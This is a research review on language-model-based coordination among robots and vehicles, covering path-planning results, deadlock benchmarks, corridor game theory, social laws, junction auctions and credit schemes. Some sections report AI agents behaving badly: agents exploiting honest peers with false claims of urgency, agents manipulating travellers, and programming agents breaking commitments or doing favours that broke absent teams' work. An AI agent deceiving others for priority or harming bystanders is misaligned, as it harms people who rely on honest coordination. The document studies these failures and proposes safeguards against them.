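Language is useful when nobody has written down the goals in a form that a planning program can read. For example, a person may tell a robot to "let me go first", or two cars may have no information about where the other is heading. *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for these cases called CaPE. A conventional planner proposes several routes. A model that reads text and images then selects one and writes a few edits, such as waiting at a point or moving the point slightly. A verifier checks each edit and deletes the unsafe ones.

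They tested it in a simulated car park, where cars exchanged messages to avoid each other.

| Method, with two cars | Success | Model's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner, no messages | 23% | none |
| GPT-5.2 draws the route itself | 20% | 40 s |
| CaPE with GPT-5.2 | 77% | 43 s |
| CaPE with a small model trained for the task | 90% | 7 s |

Neither part did well without the other. The large models also caused serious delays. On a measure that compares the ideal travel time with the actual time, CaPE with GPT-5.2 scored 5, while the conventional planner scored 15 despite its many failures. The small trained model scored 18, so specialised training may reduce the delay more than using a more powerful model would. With three cars, though, the small model's success rate fell to 50%, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 60%.

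A verifier also can't guarantee safety when it relies on predictions of what others will do. CaPE never produced a path that hit an obstacle in simulation, so its failures in the car park must have been collisions between cars. The system had only predicted the other car's path, and the prediction could be wrong. Deleting unsafe edits may also leave a plan that no longer matches what the other driver or robot asked for.

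### Tests with real robots

The results for CLiMRS, Tensor-Coord, GameChat and FACA all come from simulations. Khatana and colleagues flew only one real drone and tested coordination between two drones in simulation. Li and colleagues list other systems that ran on real robot teams, including one for construction work.

Mandi and colleagues had a real robot arm sort blocks with a person, who talked with the arm's GPT-4 agent. The person and the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected the system's mistakes and in 13 of 20 when the person didn't. Most of the problems came from the software that identified the blocks in camera images.

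CaPE's real-world test also paired a robot with a person. Ten participants each carried a plastic pipe with a wheeled robot around obstacles in a small space, and told the robot where to go. CaPE succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with either Gemini 3 Pro or the small trained model, compared with 2 of 10 for the conventional planner alone. Planning took 33 seconds with Gemini and 14 with the small model. Paths that the verifier approved could still fail because the robot did not locate itself exactly or follow the path perfectly. Edits that kept the robot further from obstacles made such failures less likely.

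## Which findings hold for robots in shared spaces

Two delivery robots that meet in a hospital corridor may belong to rival companies, each wanting its own robot to go first. Most studies of robots that talk to each other don't cover this situation. Singh and Chandra call their robots self-interested but assume that they share information honestly. In *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), simulated cars negotiated in language at junctions and lane changes, but they all ran the same system, which looked for the best plan for the group.

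There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which robots or vehicles from different makers negotiated with each other in language. *LangCoop* (2025) proposes language as a common medium for vehicles with different sensors and models, which is a good reason to run such an experiment but cannot replace it. The cars in the simulated car park of Shi and colleagues did not know each other's goals, but they all planned in the same way. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, notes that real vehicles would still need a shared picture of their surroundings, matched timing and safety checks. Any judgement about rival robots therefore relies partly on inference from software agents and older traffic research.

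### A corridor with room for one robot

Suppose two robots reach opposite ends of a narrow corridor at the same moment, and each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes gets 3 points and the other, which gets through a little later, gets 1. If both yield, neither gets through, and if both go, they collide.

| First robot's payoff, second robot's payoff | Second goes | Second yields |
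|---|---|---|
| **First goes** | −20, −20 | 3, 1 |
| **First yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria in which one robot goes and the other yields. Neither robot gains by changing its choice alone, because the one that yields would crash if it went, and the one that goes would get 0 if it yielded. But both robots face the same payoffs, so the table doesn't determine which should go.

They could also choose at random. If the other robot goes with probability *q*, going is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 20*q* on average, or 3 − 23*q*, and yielding is worth *q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/8, so it is also an equilibrium for each robot to go one time in eight. They then collide in 1 of 64 meetings, and in 49 of 64 both yield and neither gets through. Each gets an average of 1/8. A rule that alternates priority gives each robot an average of 2, 16 times as much. Under that rule, a robot that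 went out of turn would crash.

Making the robots impartial helps little. If both care only about their combined payoff, going is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 40*q* to each and yielding is worth 4*q*, so each goes one time in twelve. They crash less often but block each other in 84% of meetings instead of 77%, and their average payoff rises only from 1/8 to 1/6. If both always yielded, neither would ever get through. Impartiality solved the prisoner's dilemma with the caps because selfishness caused the problem there. The robots in the corridor have no way to tell their roles apart, so they need a convention that assigns them.

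### Language models get stuck too

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle about programs that share resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting simultaneously, got stuck at very different rates depending on the rules:

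| Condition | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|
| No messages and no rule | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents the left | 0% |

With no messages or rule, the other four models got stuck in 25–77% of runs. Agents that picked their actions at random got stuck in only 13%, probably because they did not all do the same thing at once. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of runs even when the agents took turns, because it waited too often. The tests used software agents, with 20 or 30 runs per condition, but the one-line rule about forks worked as well as three rounds of discussion and took no time.

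Cars that share a goal can also reach a standoff. Huang and colleagues describe one car that wants to turn left and another that wants to go straight, each with a single plan in which the other yields. To resolve this, they have the cars propose several plans and let an evaluator pick the best. That works if everyone accepts the evaluator, but rival owners might not accept the same one.

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents bargain over how to divide a road between self-driving cars and human drivers. Two aggressive agents agreed in 32% of runs, but in only 7% when the two groups of vehicles were equally dense, so equal claims were again the hardest to settle. Two fair-minded agents agreed in 99% of runs, but in about a quarter of runs they together claimed too little of the road to use it efficiently. The study used one small model. Each agent represented a whole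 population of vehicles, and Zhou and colleagues do not suggest that individual cars would bargain this way.

### Social laws for robots

Computer scientists proposed conventions for robots long before language models existed. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and if the robots dealt with each conflict as it arose, they might overwhelm a central arbiter with requests or have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore suggested "social laws", restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance, such as keeping to the right.

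They worked out several such laws for robots on a square grid. The simplest sends every robot around the whole grid along one fixed, snaking route. It prevents all collisions even if the robots can't detect each other, but on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot that needs to reach the cell just behind it has to travel through nearly 10,000 other cells. A better law divides the grid into large blocks separated by one-way lanes. At junctions, the robot that arrives first goes first. This law also prevents all collisions, and robots need to detect only what is in the neighbouring cells. On a large grid with relatively few robots, travelling a distance equal to the grid's width takes about three times as long as it would with no other robots. Each robot's programmer can still choose which places it visits and in what order.

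Both guarantees hold only if every robot obeys the social law. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that an agent might do better by breaking a law that everyone else follows. Tennenholtz (1998) responded in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* by defining a stable law, roughly one that no agent can gain by breaking as long as the others obey it. He also showed that some situations have no stable law.

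Keeping right is stable because a robot that drives on the left meets the others head-on. The block law contains a less stable rule that makes robots pause for a long time inside a block, mainly to save energy by avoiding repeated stops and starts. A robot whose owner cared only about speed would often arrive sooner by skipping the pause. Owners will probably follow rules like keeping right without much supervision, but someone has to enforce rules like the pause. Research on social laws has mostly continued to assume full compliance, according to *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026).

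A rival owner can also exploit a convention by building a robot that never yields. Mahadevan and colleagues treat a threat to drive on regardless as empty, which is correct if the robot can still yield, but an owner could remove that option from the software. Other robots would then have to let it through, and it would get a payoff of 3 in every meeting. If a second company did the same, the two companies' robots would crash when they met. The owners' choice of robot therefore has the same structure as the corridor game, except that they make it once, in advance. A hospital could prevent this by testing whether robots yield before letting them into the building.

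### False claims of urgency

Under alternating priority, a robot on an urgent errand sometimes has to wait for one on a less urgent errand. If robots instead let the more urgent errand go first, an owner whose false claim of urgency succeeds gets 3 instead of 1. Rival owners have the same incentive, and once every robot claims its errand is urgent, the claims are useless and the robots are back to guessing.

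Current systems would be easy to exploit with false claims to priority. The robots in GameChat always agreed on the right order, which Mahadevan and colleagues attribute to the honesty of language models. They acknowledge that the same trait would let a dishonest agent claim priority it did not deserve. *CoLMDriver* (2025) instructs negotiating cars to let vehicles with "special circumstances" pass first in emergencies. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) suggests that a car could announce a medical emergency to the cars around it.

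Singh and Chandra give a sample conversation in which two robots both claim top priority, one with a critical patient and the other with equipment for emergency surgery. They settle it by comparing distances to the hospital, and the robot 5.8 km away yields to the one 3.1 km away. A robot could have invented its patient, though sensors or a location record might expose a lie about its distance.

*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) simulated a simplified New York in which some agents tried to reach their destinations and others tried to talk them into taking routes lined with billboards. Over repeated rounds of training, the travellers became somewhat more selective about whom they trusted but remained highly vulnerable to persuasion. Better lie detection alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and traffic researchers have mostly tried to remove the incentive to lie instead.

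### Paying for the right of way

In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) designed an auction for road junctions. The driver at the front of each lane states how much a delay would cost them, and the junction's manager lets the driver with the highest stated cost go first. Each driver pays the cost of the delay they are expected to cause others.

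Suppose that waiting for one other car to pass would cost Alice 50 cents and Bob 10 cents. If both tell the truth, Alice goes first and pays 10 cents, the cost of Bob's delay. If Bob claims 60 cents, he goes first but pays 50 cents to avoid a delay that would have cost him only 10. If Alice claims 5 cents to save money, she waits and loses 50 cents instead of paying 10. Neither gains by lying, because whoever goes first pays for the other's delay. In an earlier auction by Vasirani and Ossowski, winners paid their own bids, so Alice would have tried to bid just above Bob, and her bid would have revealed little about her urgency.

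Rey and colleagues found that drivers can gain by understating their urgency if the manager charges only for delays to cars already waiting, not to those that arrive later. Their method estimates how many cars will arrive and also charges for the expected delay to them.

The payments can be small. *SPARCAS* (2019) tested payments designed to make competing robots report truthfully while they avoided each other, and about 95% of the robots never had to pay. With 75 robots, the average payment was about half a percent of what a robot gained from its trip.

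Auctions have other drawbacks. Low bidders may wait indefinitely, according to *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) cites simulations in which even a driver with unlimited money lost time behind slower cars, whose drivers may have been poorer. In the auction by Rey's group, only the driver at the front of a lane can bid, so a driver in a hurry can't bid while stuck behind a patient one. Many people would also object if a wealthy commuter could outbid someone on the way to hospital.

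### Credits and audited records

*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) replaces money with credits called karma. When two cars meet, each bids some of its credits. The higher bidder goes first and gives the credits it bid to the other car. A driver who always claims to be in a hurry soon runs out of credits, while one who gives way earns credits to use later.

In the simulation, each of 200 cars was in a hurry half of the time, and a delay carried a penalty of 3 for a hurried car and 0 for any other. Choosing at random which of two cars went first would give an average penalty of 1.5 per meeting. A controller with access to every car's urgency would halve this to 0.75, because a hurried car would wait only when both were in a hurry. Selfish cars that valued the future highly came close to the controller's result. Those that ignored the future bid everything whenever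 they were in a hurry and did much worse.

Because karma uses credit balances, agents also don't have to tell cheating from justified punishment, as they would in a reputation system. Karma works even if two cars never meet again, but it requires lasting identities. If every new car comes with free credits, an owner could register spare cars and use up their credits one after another.

For rare emergencies, checking claims afterwards is probably better than any form of bidding. A robot could state its errand, go first, and leave a signed record that an auditor can check against the hospital's records. A robot gains 2 from a false claim in the corridor, so if auditors check one claim in 20, the fine has to exceed 40 to deter lying. Ambulances could carry a credential from a public authority, so other vehicles would not have to judge their claims.

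### What carries over to robots

The table gives a judgement on the main findings about software agents, for robots whose owners are rivals.

| Finding about software agents | Does it hold for robots? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They break promises | Probably, with worse consequences | Inference |
| Tests with copies of one model can miss failures in mixed groups | Probably | Inference, plus one driving simulation |
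| Helping each other can harm bystanders | Probably | Inference |
| A mediator can make cooperation stable | Only if robots have to obey it | Game theory |
| Reputation can support cooperation | Yes, if credits replace complicated records | Simulations without language models |
| Several rounds of messages help | Only when there is time | Simulated robots with honest messages |
| A check can stop a bad deal | Yes, but nobody can undo a crash | Simulated robots |

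Pairs of programming agents in *CooperBench* often failed because one of them broke a commitment. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and one says "I will yield." If the other gains 3 points by going when the promise is kept, and loses many more in a crash, it should go only if such promises are kept at least seven times in eight. The agents in *DPBench* did what they had announced 76% of the time. At that rate, a robot that trusted the promise would lose 2.5 points on average, so it should wait until it sees the other slow down.

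Robot researchers also mostly test copies of one model. In the driving simulation in the table, which Hammond and colleagues described, a mix of models trained on American and Indian rules mostly failed to clear a path for an ambulance. Mixing models doesn't always cause trouble. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found preliminary evidence that teams of a stronger and a weaker model score between what each scores with copies of itself. But all the Hanabi players followed the same rules, which robots from two makers may not do.

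Agents can harm bystanders without bad intentions. Programming agents did each other favours that broke the work of absent teams. Similarly, two robots could agree to pass each other by using the edges of a pavement, which would force a wheelchair user to stop. The wheelchair user can't join the robots' conversation, and a verifier that checks only for collisions will approve the plan.

### Traffic controllers

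A traffic controller is the natural mediator for robots. *ROBOPOL* (2025) proposes a robot that stands at a junction, grants or delays access, and communicates with connected vehicles and pedestrians. In *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (2025), a roadside computer uses a language model to decide the order in which cars pass.

With the caps, it was safe to let agents ignore the mediator because they gained nothing by refusing to delegate, but in the corridor a robot can gain by refusing. If both robots delegate and the controller picks one at random to go first, each gets 2 on average. If one refuses and drives on, a sensible controller makes the other yield, and the robot that refused gets 3. The controller could remove this gain only by sending the other robot into the corridor anyway at least one time in 23, which nobody would accept. Robots therefore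 need a controller with the authority to punish refusal, such as a building manager who can ban them or a police force that can fine their owners.

### Seeing, braking and talking

Robots can see each other, an advantage that bargaining software lacks. An owner can lie about a robot's errand but can't easily hide where the robot is or whether it is slowing down. Conventions for rival robots should therefore depend on visible facts wherever possible, such as which robot arrived first. GameChat's fallback already does this by letting the nearer robot go first.

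A verifier that vetoes dangerous plans is another advantage, although it is harder to use with rivals. The cars that Khatana and colleagues tested sent each other their intended paths, but a competitor might withhold or falsify its path. Each robot can still run its own verifier on what it observes, and brake if it finds danger.

Robots with good brakes still need a convention. If braking turned every crash in the corridor into a standoff worth 0, going would be less risky, so each robot would go three times in four. They would still block each other in 10 of 16 meetings and get an average of 3/4 each, far less than the 2 they would get by alternating. They would also depend on their brakes in more than half of all meetings. If the brakes failed more than once in 36 uses, these robots would crash more often than robots that had no brakes and went only one time in eight.

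Findings that depend on long conversations carry over least well to robots in shared spaces. The agents in *DPBench* needed more than one round of messages to avoid getting stuck, and a moving car may not have time for that. A collision also can't be reversed the way an overpriced phone can be returned. Owners who want to bargain at length can do so beforehand. For example, two companies' agents could negotiate overnight over who uses a shared corridor at which hours, with a contract and a person to approve it, and the robots would only have to follow the timetable the next day.
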